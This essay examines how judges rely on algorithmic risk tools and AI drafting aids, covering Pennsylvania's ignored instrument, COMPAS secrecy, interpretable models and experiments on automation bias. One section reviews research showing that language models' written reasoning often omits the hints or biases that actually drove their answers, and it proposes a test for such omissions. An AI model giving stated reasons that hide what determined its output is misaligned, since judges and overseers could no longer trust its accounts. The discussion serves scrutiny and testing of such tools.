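Whether an override improves a decision seems to depend on the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) of 62 bail judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, while the unsuccessful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a poor predictor of how a defendant will behave.

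### The instrument that Pennsylvania judges ignored

In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, after a decade of preparation. The instrument adds up points for facts such as age, sex and earlier convictions. Critics objected so strongly during its development that the state's sentencing commission hid the score from judges. The form now shows only "Additional Information", a prompt to order a pre-sentence report, for people at low or high risk, and "NA" for everyone else.

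Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges about Pennsylvania's sentence risk assessment instrument. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case in which it had affected their decision to order a presentence report. The sample is small, at 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached, but judges who agree to an interview about risk tools are probably more interested in them than most. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

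Distrust of algorithms was not the main reason. Judges had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. In some counties a report takes 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Many didn't know what the instrument did or where to find its output. One judge didn't believe the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted it.

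Pruss criticises other researchers for assuming, without evidence, that officials rely uncritically on predictive tools. The Pennsylvania interviews support that criticism, but they don't show judges exercising much critical judgement either. All but two of the judges had some misconception about the instrument, for example that it showed them risk scores. They had dismissed it without examining it. Errors in the instrument were therefore fairly harmless, but these judges would not have benefited from a good one either. It is hard to say how far this result extends to other tools, because this instrument prints two words and requests more paperwork, which makes it unusually easy to ignore.

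### Warnings of automation bias and the laboratory evidence

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi looked for signs that anchoring, automation bias and framing lead judges to rely too much on algorithmic advice, and found few. Their review concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". One of their main reasons is the fading effect in Virginia. Many legal writers nevertheless expect over-reliance, and Sivri's 2025 legal thesis warns that AI advice can sway judges in all three of these ways.

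Some evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which members of the public usually stand in for judges. In one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. This figure can understate the advice's influence, because people have no reason to change an answer that already agrees with it. If participants had agreed with the advice from the start in 70% of cases, for example, they would have changed their predictions in 7 of every 30 cases where they disagreed, or nearly a quarter. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. So they followed some of its good advice, but not all of it.

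Neither result shows how people respond to bad advice, and experiments on that question are more worrying. When experimenters raised or lowered real COMPAS scores by three points, online participants who saw the raised scores rated the same defendants' risk at about 6 out of 10 on average, compared with about 4 for those who saw the lowered scores. Anchoring affects lawyers too. In a German experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled a high number chose eight months on average, compared with five for those who rolled a low number.

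These findings conflict with the field evidence less than they seem to. Virginia's cover page displays the guideline range, but the risk tool adds only a tick beneath it, and Pennsylvania's instrument adds only a pair of words. Neither tool gives judges its own number of months to start from, as a system that proposes "30 months" would. A judge could be influenced by that proposal in every case and still reject it every time, choosing 26 or 34 months instead. Counting overrides would miss this influence and make the judge look fully independent.

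Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right that the evidence does not show judges simply obeying risk scores. But it covers only a few simple tools, nearly all American, and seldom shows which recommendations were wrong, so it reveals more about how far judges follow recommendations than about how well they check them.

### When the institution relies on the tool

A tool can influence a sentence even if the judge never consults it. A Dutch judge who distrusted algorithms could have skipped OxRec's estimate but still been influenced by its swapped formulas by following the probation officer's recommendation.

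In Virginia, too, an institution made the important choices. The commission set the cut-off to meet the legislature's 25% target, raised it by three points in 2004, and later dropped employment and marital status from the worksheet. Each change could affect whether a person's box on the cover page was ticked, but the box looked the same to the judge. Studies of individual overrides would not detect this kind of reliance. The premise about uncritical use looks strongest here, given that the Dutch service used its faulty software for more than seven years.

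Public opinion may not put much pressure on courts to look more closely. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants in two experiments judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. The experimenters also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief, according to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, NJB's notice for a seminar on the research.

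In experiments, people considered purely algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones. Adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the reviewer did very little. It closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people viewed joint decisions much like human ones. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. These experiments measured perceptions rather than how courts behave, but they suggest that a court that merely signed off on a machine's recommendations could escape criticism for a long time.

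### From scores to fluent drafts

Most of this evidence concerns a score or a tick, and there are good reasons for caution in applying it to language models. A judge can ignore a tick without extra work, but rejecting a draft ruling means writing another one. A draft also includes reasons, so the judge in our burglary example might dismiss a score of three out of four but find it harder to dismiss a well-written paragraph explaining that two earlier convictions had failed to deter the burglar. And if an AI summary of the file leaves out the burglar's job, the judge has no recommendation to override and would have to notice the omission.

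On the other hand, a judge can question a draft in ways that a bare score doesn't allow, for example by looking up the cases it cites. A judge who decides before the model drafts any reasons, as in the Shenzhen practice that Liu and Li describe, is also less likely to anchor on a proposed outcome.

The largest experiment so far with sitting judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT, an assistant that answers questions using Pakistani statutes and rulings, along with training in how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third, a control group, received only the general course. Before the experiment, about a quarter of the judges were familiar with language models.

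According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, judges without specific training had logged in to the AI assistant only about 20 times on average after 40 weeks, compared with nearly 60 times for those who had it. Most requests concerned legal research or writing, but in about a fifth of them, judges asked the assistant to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own. Training made judges more likely to decide for themselves and use the assistant to write up their reasons. A court that only hands out accounts may therefore get more delegation than one that teaches judges what the tool is bad at.

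Courts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases, by about 6.3% at a typical level of exposure. The rate of appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the writing, if anything, improved. JudgeGPT ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model, and newer models make fewer mistakes. That reduces the harm from trusting them, but judges may also check them less, since a judge who has found nothing wrong in 50 drafts has little reason to read the next one closely.

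None of these measures distinguishes judges who checked the assistant's answers from those who accepted them unchecked. To do that, experimenters would have to plant known errors in its output on mock case files and count how many ended up in the judgments. Appeals are a poor substitute, because an invented precedent is discovered on appeal only if one of the parties looks it up.

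## What it means for a judge to understand a system's rationale

Most of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed misunderstood their state's risk instrument, even though it only adds up points for a few facts about the defendant. The proposed safeguard would require judges to understand a system's rationale before relying on it. That could mean knowing what the system predicts, how much weight it gives to facts such as the defendant's age, or how often its results are wrong. A judge may know some of these things and not others.

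### Four things to understand

| What the judge needs to know | What the judge needs to see |
| --- | --- |
| What the tool predicts, and for whom | The exact definition of the outcome, and a description of the past cases behind the tool |
| Which facts it uses, and with what weights | The points table or formula, including the cut-offs between risk bands |
| Why this defendant got this result | The answers recorded for the defendant, plus the formula or a way to rerun the tool with different answers |
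| When the result is likely to be wrong | Error rates for each score and group of people, preferably local, and a list of cases the tool does not suit |

"Risk" can refer to different outcomes in different tools. The Public Safety Assessment predicts, among other outcomes, a new arrest before trial, and a citation or summons counts as an arrest, according to *How the PSA Works*, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's guide for courts that use the tool. In the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), a rearrest counts only if it happens in Pennsylvania within three years and leads to a conviction. So someone who is arrested but later acquitted has "failed" under the first definition but not the second. The Pennsylvania proposal also left out negotiated pleas and cases in which drunk driving was the most serious offence. A judge can learn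 these definitions and exclusions from a few pages of documentation.

A judge who sees a system's weights without its cut-offs can misread their effect. The Pennsylvania proposal gave one point to men and none to women. In effect, this was a discount for women, who reoffended less often than men (26% against 35%), although it looks like a penalty for men. When the commission tried removing the point, the cut-offs also moved down, so men stayed in the same risk bands. The share of women classed as low risk fell from 30.5% to 17.3%, and the share classed as high risk rose from 7.9% to 14%.

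A judge also needs to know what an error rate measures. A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the Pennsylvania instrument for the commission and found that 48% of the people the instrument classed as high risk did not reoffend, while 16% of those it classed as low risk did. The commission objected that the instrument had correctly identified 77% of the people who went on to reoffend. Both figures are correct, but a judge sentencing a high-risk defendant needs the students' figure, because the judge knows how the instrument classed the defendant but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Even the 48% may not apply to that defendant, because it comes from splitting 45,852 offenders into two nearly equal groups, whereas the proposed instrument would have classed only about 4% of offenders as high risk.

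The commission had planned to give judges most of this information in a summary sheet listing the factors behind the defendant's score, the reoffending rate at each score and the instrument's accuracy. It dropped the sheet after the Pennsylvania Bar Association argued that defendants would face less prejudice if judges did not see a concrete number. The concern was reasonable, but dropping the sheet also took away the information judges would need to assess the tool.

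### A score worked out by hand

The Public Safety Assessment is for decisions about release before trial, so it does not predict what someone will do after serving a sentence. It is still a good tool to practise on because its makers publish the whole formula. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains that researchers chose the tool's nine factors using 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions.

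Take the 22-year-old burglar from the earlier example, just after his arrest. Suppose that one of his two convictions was for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) and the other for a felony, and that neither was violent. He has no other charge pending, has never received a jail or prison sentence, and missed one court date last year. The points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives this result for the risk of a new arrest:

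| Factor | His answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age at arrest | 22 | 2 |
| Other charge pending | No | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | None | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | One | 1 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | No | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

A second table converts five points to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the risk of missing court, he gets one point for having a conviction and two for the missed date, and the total of three also converts to a 4. He has one point on the scale for violent crime, and the tool raises a "violence flag" only at four.

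The judge can now see that two of the defendant's five points for a new arrest come from his age. At 23 he would have had three points and a score of 3. His job is not a factor in the scores, so the judge can take it into account without counting it twice. The burglary charge is not a factor either. If the charge had been violent, he would have had three points on the violence scale, still too few for a flag, and his other two scores would have stayed the same. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, warn that this may surprise judges, who might expect the current charge to weigh far more than an old conviction.

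The tables don't show how often people with a score of 4 are actually arrested. The judge needs outcomes from past cases to learn that.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) allows only a computer to calculate official scores, because people make mistakes. But each report must list the defendant's result on all nine factors alongside the three scores, so a defence lawyer can check the arithmetic in a couple of minutes. Allowing this check seems sensible after the Dutch case.

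Now suppose that the formula is secret and the report shows only the 4. A 45-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one felony conviction also has five points, and so the same score. The judge could not tell from the report that the older man's score reflects an arrest while another case was open, whereas the burglar's partly reflects his youth, which many judges treat as a reason for mercy.

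Mistakes would also be invisible. If the missed court date belonged to another man with the same name, the burglar's correct scores would be 3 for a new arrest and 2 for missing court, instead of 4 and 4. If his lawyer had the answers but not the weights, the lawyer could spot the mistake but could not show that it changed the scores.

### What outsiders could learn about COMPAS

Eric Loomis's COMPAS result was a bar chart on a scale of one to ten, as Chan (2024) notes in *Weaponization of Trade Secret Law*. Northpointe, the company now called Equivant, publishes an outline of the formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reproduce the version for violent reoffending in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. It is a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of noncompliance, and problems with education and work. The company prints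 the letter *w* in place of the weights, so a reader can tell that the score falls with age but not by how much.

The last three terms in the sum are summaries of answers to a questionnaire, which has up to 137 items. The company discloses which questions go into each summary but not how it combines the answers. Accounts of the main inputs also differ. In the *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016), the score for general reoffending draws mainly on criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency. Rudin and colleagues list criminal involvement, substance abuse, and education and work. The two lists may describe different versions of the tool.

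Rudin and colleagues used public records from Broward County, Florida, to try to work out how age affects the score. They reasoned that the lowest score at each age should belong to someone with a first arrest and no risk factors other than age. When plotted against age, these lowest scores formed a curve. They would have formed a straight line if each year of age lowered the score by a fixed amount, as the company's formula implies. The researchers could not confirm the finding because they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse.

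The curved relationship between age and COMPAS scores matters for the dispute over race. Angwin and fellow journalists fitted a model to the scores and concluded that Black defendants scored higher than white defendants with similar records, but their model assumed a different relationship with age. Once Rudin and colleagues allowed for the curve, they found that COMPAS need not depend on race except through age and criminal history. This does not affect the journalists' count of false positives, which did not use the model. Both teams had to guess at the formula because the company had not shown it to them.

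The researchers also found people with long criminal records and low scores, but couldn't tell whether the scores were correct or resulted from typing errors or faulty calculations. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers what would happen if staff entered 1% of answers incorrectly. If errors were independent, 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers would contain at least one mistake, compared with 9% for the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this.

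### Trade secrets and protective orders

Companies keep their formulas secret to stop competitors from copying them. They have more reason to do this if the product is easy to replace, since nobody would pay for each prediction if a free points table worked as well. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, with conditions, despite its secret formula.

*Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing* (Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) recommends protective orders as a middle option between secrecy and full disclosure. Under such an order, a court gives named people access to confidential material and forbids them to pass it on. The paper also recommends saving a snapshot of the algorithm and the defendant's data for every assessment, because a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines it.

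New York's parole board must consider COMPAS scores. In one case, prisoners serving life sentences for crimes they had committed as juveniles argued that the tool counted their youth against them. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13 and had a high score for violence at 26. Northpointe's documents confirmed that age affected the scores but did not show how much.

In February 2021 a federal court ordered Northpointe to hand over its statistical models and the data behind them, which only lawyers and experts could see. The prisoners' lawyers could not understand the material without help and wanted to show it to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a prominent critic of COMPAS. Northpointe replied that giving her access would threaten its "very existence". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), let her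 see it. She had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the order, and the court noted that money could usually compensate Northpointe for a leak.

This helped only the prisoners' lawyers. Only eight named lawyers and approved experts could read the material. They could not file it publicly or discuss it with the prisoners, and they had to return every copy to the company or destroy it when the case ended. A judge using COMPAS elsewhere would still not know how much age counted. The lawsuit had also been running for more than three years by then, and a judge with a sentencing hearing next week cannot wait that long. Protective orders therefore suit lawsuits and audits better than everyday sentencing.

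### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Publishing a formula does not help much if nobody can follow it. A judge who received every tree in a random forest would learn little about how the model reached its output. One response is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. Another is to keep the complex model and add a post hoc explanation, in which a second method or the model itself accounts for the output afterwards.

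Rudin argues for interpretable models. A common kind of post hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the original. If it imitated the original perfectly, the court could use the simpler model instead. If it doesn't, it is sometimes wrong, and the judge cannot tell when. An explanation that matches the original in 90% of cases is wrong about one defendant in ten. According to Garrett and Rudin, the errors tend to fall on borderline cases, where a judge most needs an explanation, and different explanation methods often contradict each other.

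An imitation of a tool can match its output perfectly and still give the wrong reasons for it. Suppose a tool uses age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. An imitation that uses race could predict the tool's output quite well, and the judge would read that a man is high risk because he is Black. That would be false, since the tool never used his race. Rudin thinks the journalists' model of COMPAS had this flaw.

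This argument is strong against explanations that imitate a whole model, but weaker against narrower ones. "With the same record at 23, he would have scored 3 instead of 4" can be exactly true of the most opaque system, because anyone with access can change the age and run it again. But such a statement covers one change to one fact. The judge would need dozens of them to learn what a points table shows at a glance. (Whether judges make better decisions when they have an explanation is a separate question.)

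The case for interpretable models would be weaker if they predicted badly. For reoffending, they seem to do about as well as complex ones. Rudin's main example is a rule that a machine-learning program found by searching through past cases. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who

- has more than three prior crimes,
- is male and aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior crimes.

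Rudin reports that this rule is as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts that the 22-year-old burglar, with his two convictions, will be arrested again, but the prediction would change on his 24th birthday. A judge can see that this cutoff is crude and give the prediction less weight for someone aged 23 and eleven months. The rule also gives only a yes or a no, so it does not provide well-calibrated probabilities, even if it is as accurate as COMPAS.

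Much of the evidence comes from Rudin and collaborators, who develop interpretable methods themselves, but an independent comparison they cite, Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2013), supports the same conclusion. A plausible explanation is that whether someone reoffends within two years depends heavily on chance and on circumstances that no court records. When outcomes are this noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

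Other scholars expect a trade-off. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Deeks (2019) writes that making an algorithm explainable "may result in a decrease in its accuracy". Garrett and Rudin limit their claim about simple models to tables of facts such as age and number of convictions, and accept that neural networks, the technology behind language models, do best on images, sound and long texts. If a future system read whole case files and predicted reoffending much better than any points table, insisting on an interpretable model would lead to 100 more wrong predictions per 10,000 defendants for each percentage point of accuracy lost.

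Rudin partly answers this. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Because her team could read its models, it found and corrected mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. Criminal records also contain many mistakes. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problem may require a black box but says she has never come across such a problem.

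### The reasons that a language model writes

A language model can give reasons for any answer in clear prose, but it generates them in the same way as the rest of its text. Nothing guarantees that these reasons are "faithful", the term researchers use for reasons that describe what produced the answer.

To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that favours one answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account would mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also change the answer without changing the stated reasons, according to *Does Inference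 Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026).

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found similar problems with naturally worded questions. Models had systematic biases that their written reasoning never mentioned, and they sometimes used clearly illogical shortcuts to reach an answer. Reasoning models did better, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews further evidence that their written reasoning is substantially more faithful. It also describes a failure in which the stated reasons look faithful but leave out a key factor. A judge would find that omission especially hard to notice because every sentence in the draft might be true.

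Suppose a model reads the burglar's file and proposes 18 months, giving his two earlier convictions as the decisive reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, describes a method for checking stated reasons that a tester can apply here. The tester deletes the convictions from a copy of the file and runs the model on it several times. If the proposals stay at around 18 months, the convictions were not decisive. The tester can also change something the draft does not mention, such as the sentence the prosecutor asked for. If the proposed sentence rises with the prosecutor's request while the written reasons stay the same, the draft has left out an important influence.

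A judge can assess a legal argument on its merits without knowing how its author reached the conclusion. Judges already do this with lawyers, who write arguments for conclusions they have already reached. This works well for a question such as whether evidence is admissible, where the argument either supports the answer or doesn't. It works less well for the length of a sentence. "Two earlier convictions failed to deter him" supports 12 months about as well as it supports 24, so a system's reasons can be sound while something else determines the number.

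### Whether proven reliability is enough

Garrett and Rudin want defendants to have a right to "glass box" AI, meaning interpretable models that judges, lawyers and jurors can fully understand. The government would have to justify any exception, and they expect it would rarely succeed, because secrecy does not make a system more accurate. They cite DNA software from New York's medical examiner. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code, concerns about its accuracy emerged and the laboratory stopped using it. The FBI used faulty DNA statistics for more than fifteen years without publishing them, so no outsider could find the mistakes. But publication does not guarantee that mistakes will be found, as the OxRec case shows.

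Deeks would leave more to the courts. She wants judges to demand explanations case by case, so that a "common law" develops about what kind of explanation a sentencing judge, a defendant or a jury should get. Sentencing judges have reason to ask, since they must justify their sentences and do not want them overturned on appeal. This approach can adapt as the technology changes, but it works only if judges ask for explanations, and Garrett and Rudin observe that judges have mostly allowed police and prosecutors to use black boxes. They also fear that a court which accepts a post hoc explanation may give the system more authority than it deserves.

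Some judges and scholars think a system can be trustworthy even if nobody understands it. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court accepted proprietary DNA software because studies had found it reliable, although its developer had taken part in many of them. This view has some force because a court can measure how often a secret tool is right, as researchers have done with COMPAS, and a good record is better evidence than a formula that merely looks sensible. But predictions of reoffending are harder to check than DNA results. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check the software's answer immediately. Researchers have to wait years to check a prediction, and they never learn what people in prison would have done outside.

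The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao objects to holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. Human judges are opaque too, so he would compare AI with current judges rather than with an ideal that no court has achieved. Virginia's judges varied widely in how often they gave low-risk offenders an alternative sentence, and nobody can look up the weights they used. *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a reply to Chiao, agrees that a modest improvement on current practice is worth having, but argues that we need some ideal to know what counts as an improvement. OxRec's faults could also affect advice to courts across the Netherlands, whereas a judge's hidden habits affect only the cases in one courtroom.

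The disagreement depends partly on how a judge uses the output. A judge who adopted every recommendation would mainly need to know how often the tool was right. But judges are supposed to combine a score with everything else they know, so they need to know what the score already includes, which even excellent accuracy figures would not show. If the burglar's judge adds six months because young offenders often reoffend, and the tool has already given him points for being young, his age counts against him twice.

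Requiring a published, readable formula for risk scores looks worthwhile, because simple models predict about as well as complex ones and the requirement has few drawbacks. Language models have no such formula. A court can define what a model is for, measure its errors and rerun it on altered files, but it cannot list the weight the model gives each factor. Read strictly, the requirement would rule out using a language model to propose sentences. Using one to summarize the file is less of a problem, because the judge can check each statement against the original documents, which nobody can do for a proposed sentence of 18 months.

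## Whether explanations and training help people catch a tool's errors

A readable formula protects the 22-year-old burglar only if someone uses it to catch a mistake. Suppose again that the missed court date in his risk report belongs to another man. A judge who sees that date among the reasons for the score may check the court record and find the error. But the judge may also trust the score more because it comes with reasons. Researchers have run many experiments on which reaction is more common, though most tested people other than judges on tasks unrelated to courts.

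### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Researchers need a task with known answers to measure this.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 adverts for second-hand cars were reasonable. Three experts had already decided the right answers. An AI system gave advice on every car, and the researchers chose the adverts so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also read the AI's written explanation. The table shows the results per 100 decisions.

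| | Advice followed | Advice rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right | Appropriate: 52 without an explanation, 56 with one | Under-reliance: 23 without, 19 with |
| Advice wrong | Over-reliance: 15 without, 16 with | Appropriate: 10 without, 9 with |

Explanations raised the number of correct decisions from 62 to 65, but only because participants followed right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). They were no better at rejecting wrong advice (37.7%, compared with 40.0% without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance). Following the advice more often improved the results because the advice was usually right. Someone who followed all of it without reading any adverts would have made 75 correct decisions.

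Some participants also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. The researchers had arranged the adverts so that agreement between these verdicts did not make the advice more likely to be right, but people still took it as confirmation. Those who saw the separate verdicts followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). At those rates, showing the verdicts would cause more errors than it prevented with any tool that is right less than about 55% of the time. A judge might be falsely reassured in the same way by a probation officer's opinion that matches the risk score, if the officer saw the score first.

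### How much explanations add on average

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled the results of 27 articles. People who had AI advice with an explanation outperformed people working unaided by 0.52 standard deviations, which means the average person with this help did better than about 70% of those without it. Most of that benefit came from the advice. Adding an explanation improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over advice alone, so the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those with only the advice, where 50% would mean no benefit.

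Even that gain may be overstated, since it was 0.05 and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the most reliable studies, but 0.28 in the least reliable. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others. "Counterfactual" explanations, such as telling a judge that the burglar would have scored 3 instead of 4 at age 23, had an average effect of about zero.

An average like this could hide a real improvement in catching errors if explanations also led people to reject good advice. The used-car results suggest the opposite, as did earlier work. Mishra and colleagues note that researchers found in 2021 that explanations made people more willing to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

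People often like explanations that don't improve their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted about as much advice as before and were no more confident in their decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy on a hard task rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding explanations did not raise accuracy further, although participants had become more confident. If judges say in a survey that a tool's explanations are helpful, that is therefore very weak evidence that the explanations improve their decisions.

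Persuasive explanations may make people worse at catching a tool's errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by a language model's explanation. With the prediction alone, 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with explanations designed to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, but a draft ruling written to support an 18-month sentence is more like the persuasive explanations than the neutral ones.

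### Explanations that a person can check

Explanations sometimes help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments on two tasks. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive texts. Explanations made little difference when people had to tell whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained little that a reader didn't already know.

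It also seems to matter whether people check the evidence as well as the explanation. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, found that people who trusted the AI more also used its explanations more, while those who trusted it less tended to turn to the underlying evidence. This is a correlation, but one participant's comment, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," suggests that distrust led to checking. If so, giving sceptical and trusting judges the same documents would not make them equally careful.

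The useful part of a risk score's explanation, then, is probably the list of recorded answers. A judge or defence lawyer can check "one missed court date" against the court's own records in a minute, but they can't do that with a general statement that the defendant's history indicates an elevated risk. Neither kind of explanation would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas, because the answers on the form were correct and the mistake came afterwards.

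### An experiment with simulated parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 American laypeople to grant or deny parole. They adapted the candidates' profiles from the Florida COMPAS data so that reoffending was equally common across races and sexes. Each participant decided eight cases unaided, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation plus a "fairness explanation", a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased and against whom.

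Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Participants agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without the charts and 57% with them, not a significant difference. But the researchers concluded that the charts made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 26.6 percentage points without any help, 16.7 with the AI's recommendations, and 11.1 with both the recommendations and the charts.

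Chance could account for most or all of that improvement, because the researchers counted a gap in either direction as bias, and small samples produce large gaps by luck. A participant with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points between their accuracy for Black and white candidates when judging four of each, about 19 points with eight of each, and about 14 with sixteen of each. Those are the numbers of cases in the three parts of the experiment, and the expected gaps shrink in much the same way as the reported ones. Daish and colleagues say that they simulated the effect of the unequal numbers beforehand and found it non-significant, but repeating the experiment with equal numbers of cases would settle the matter.

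The experiment also couldn't show whether explanations help people catch errors. Its recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the researchers generated the charts with random numbers, so the charts couldn't have helped even a careful participant find the right answer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have people give their own answer before they see the tool's. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes the early experiments. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that obstacles such as having to answer first reduced over-reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked these designs less because they took more effort. In 2023 Cabitza and colleagues found that, in medical diagnosis, some people who answered first stuck to their answer when the AI was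 right.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on criminal cases. They gave 150 people in Spain three cases to read, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Some participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and others saw the assessment first.

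In the third case, 66.2% of participants who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave the right answer, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen its mistake. Most of this advantage disappeared once the first group saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answers. At that step, only 43.2% of them chose the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the AI first, and this difference could be due to chance.

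Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the AI's wrong assessment, but another 67 chose "medium", even though the witnesses all supported the same conclusion. A count of overrides would have missed the AI's influence on those 67 people. The AI's advice also helped when it was right. Of the people who had seen it, 63.2% got both of the other cases right, compared with 35.1% of those judging alone.

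More recent work with professionals also suggests that forming an opinion first gives only partial protection against a tool's errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but its mistakes led them to abandon correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and more under time pressure. A tool's estimates would probably influence sentencing judges in busy courts in the same way.

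Deciding first is still useful because it leaves a record of what the judge thought without the tool. If the judge writes down 12 months, opens the risk score and changes the sentence to 18, the defence can ask why. Courts would have to reorganise their paperwork to allow this, since the score is usually in the same pre-sentence report as the facts the judge needs.

Requiring judges to give reasons for departing from a tool's assessment may not achieve much by itself. In 2013, Kentucky's Supreme Court told judges to give written reasons if they imposed cash bail on lower-risk defendants. According to *Judging Risk*, a California Law Review article on how courts use these tools, some judges just wrote "flight risk" or "danger".

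### Whether the results apply to judges

The participants in the used-car, parole and Spanish experiments were laypeople, and trained judges might do better. Romeo and Conti found that professional experience protected people most consistently against automation bias, though far from completely. In a 2023 experiment on mammograms, wrong AI suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%.

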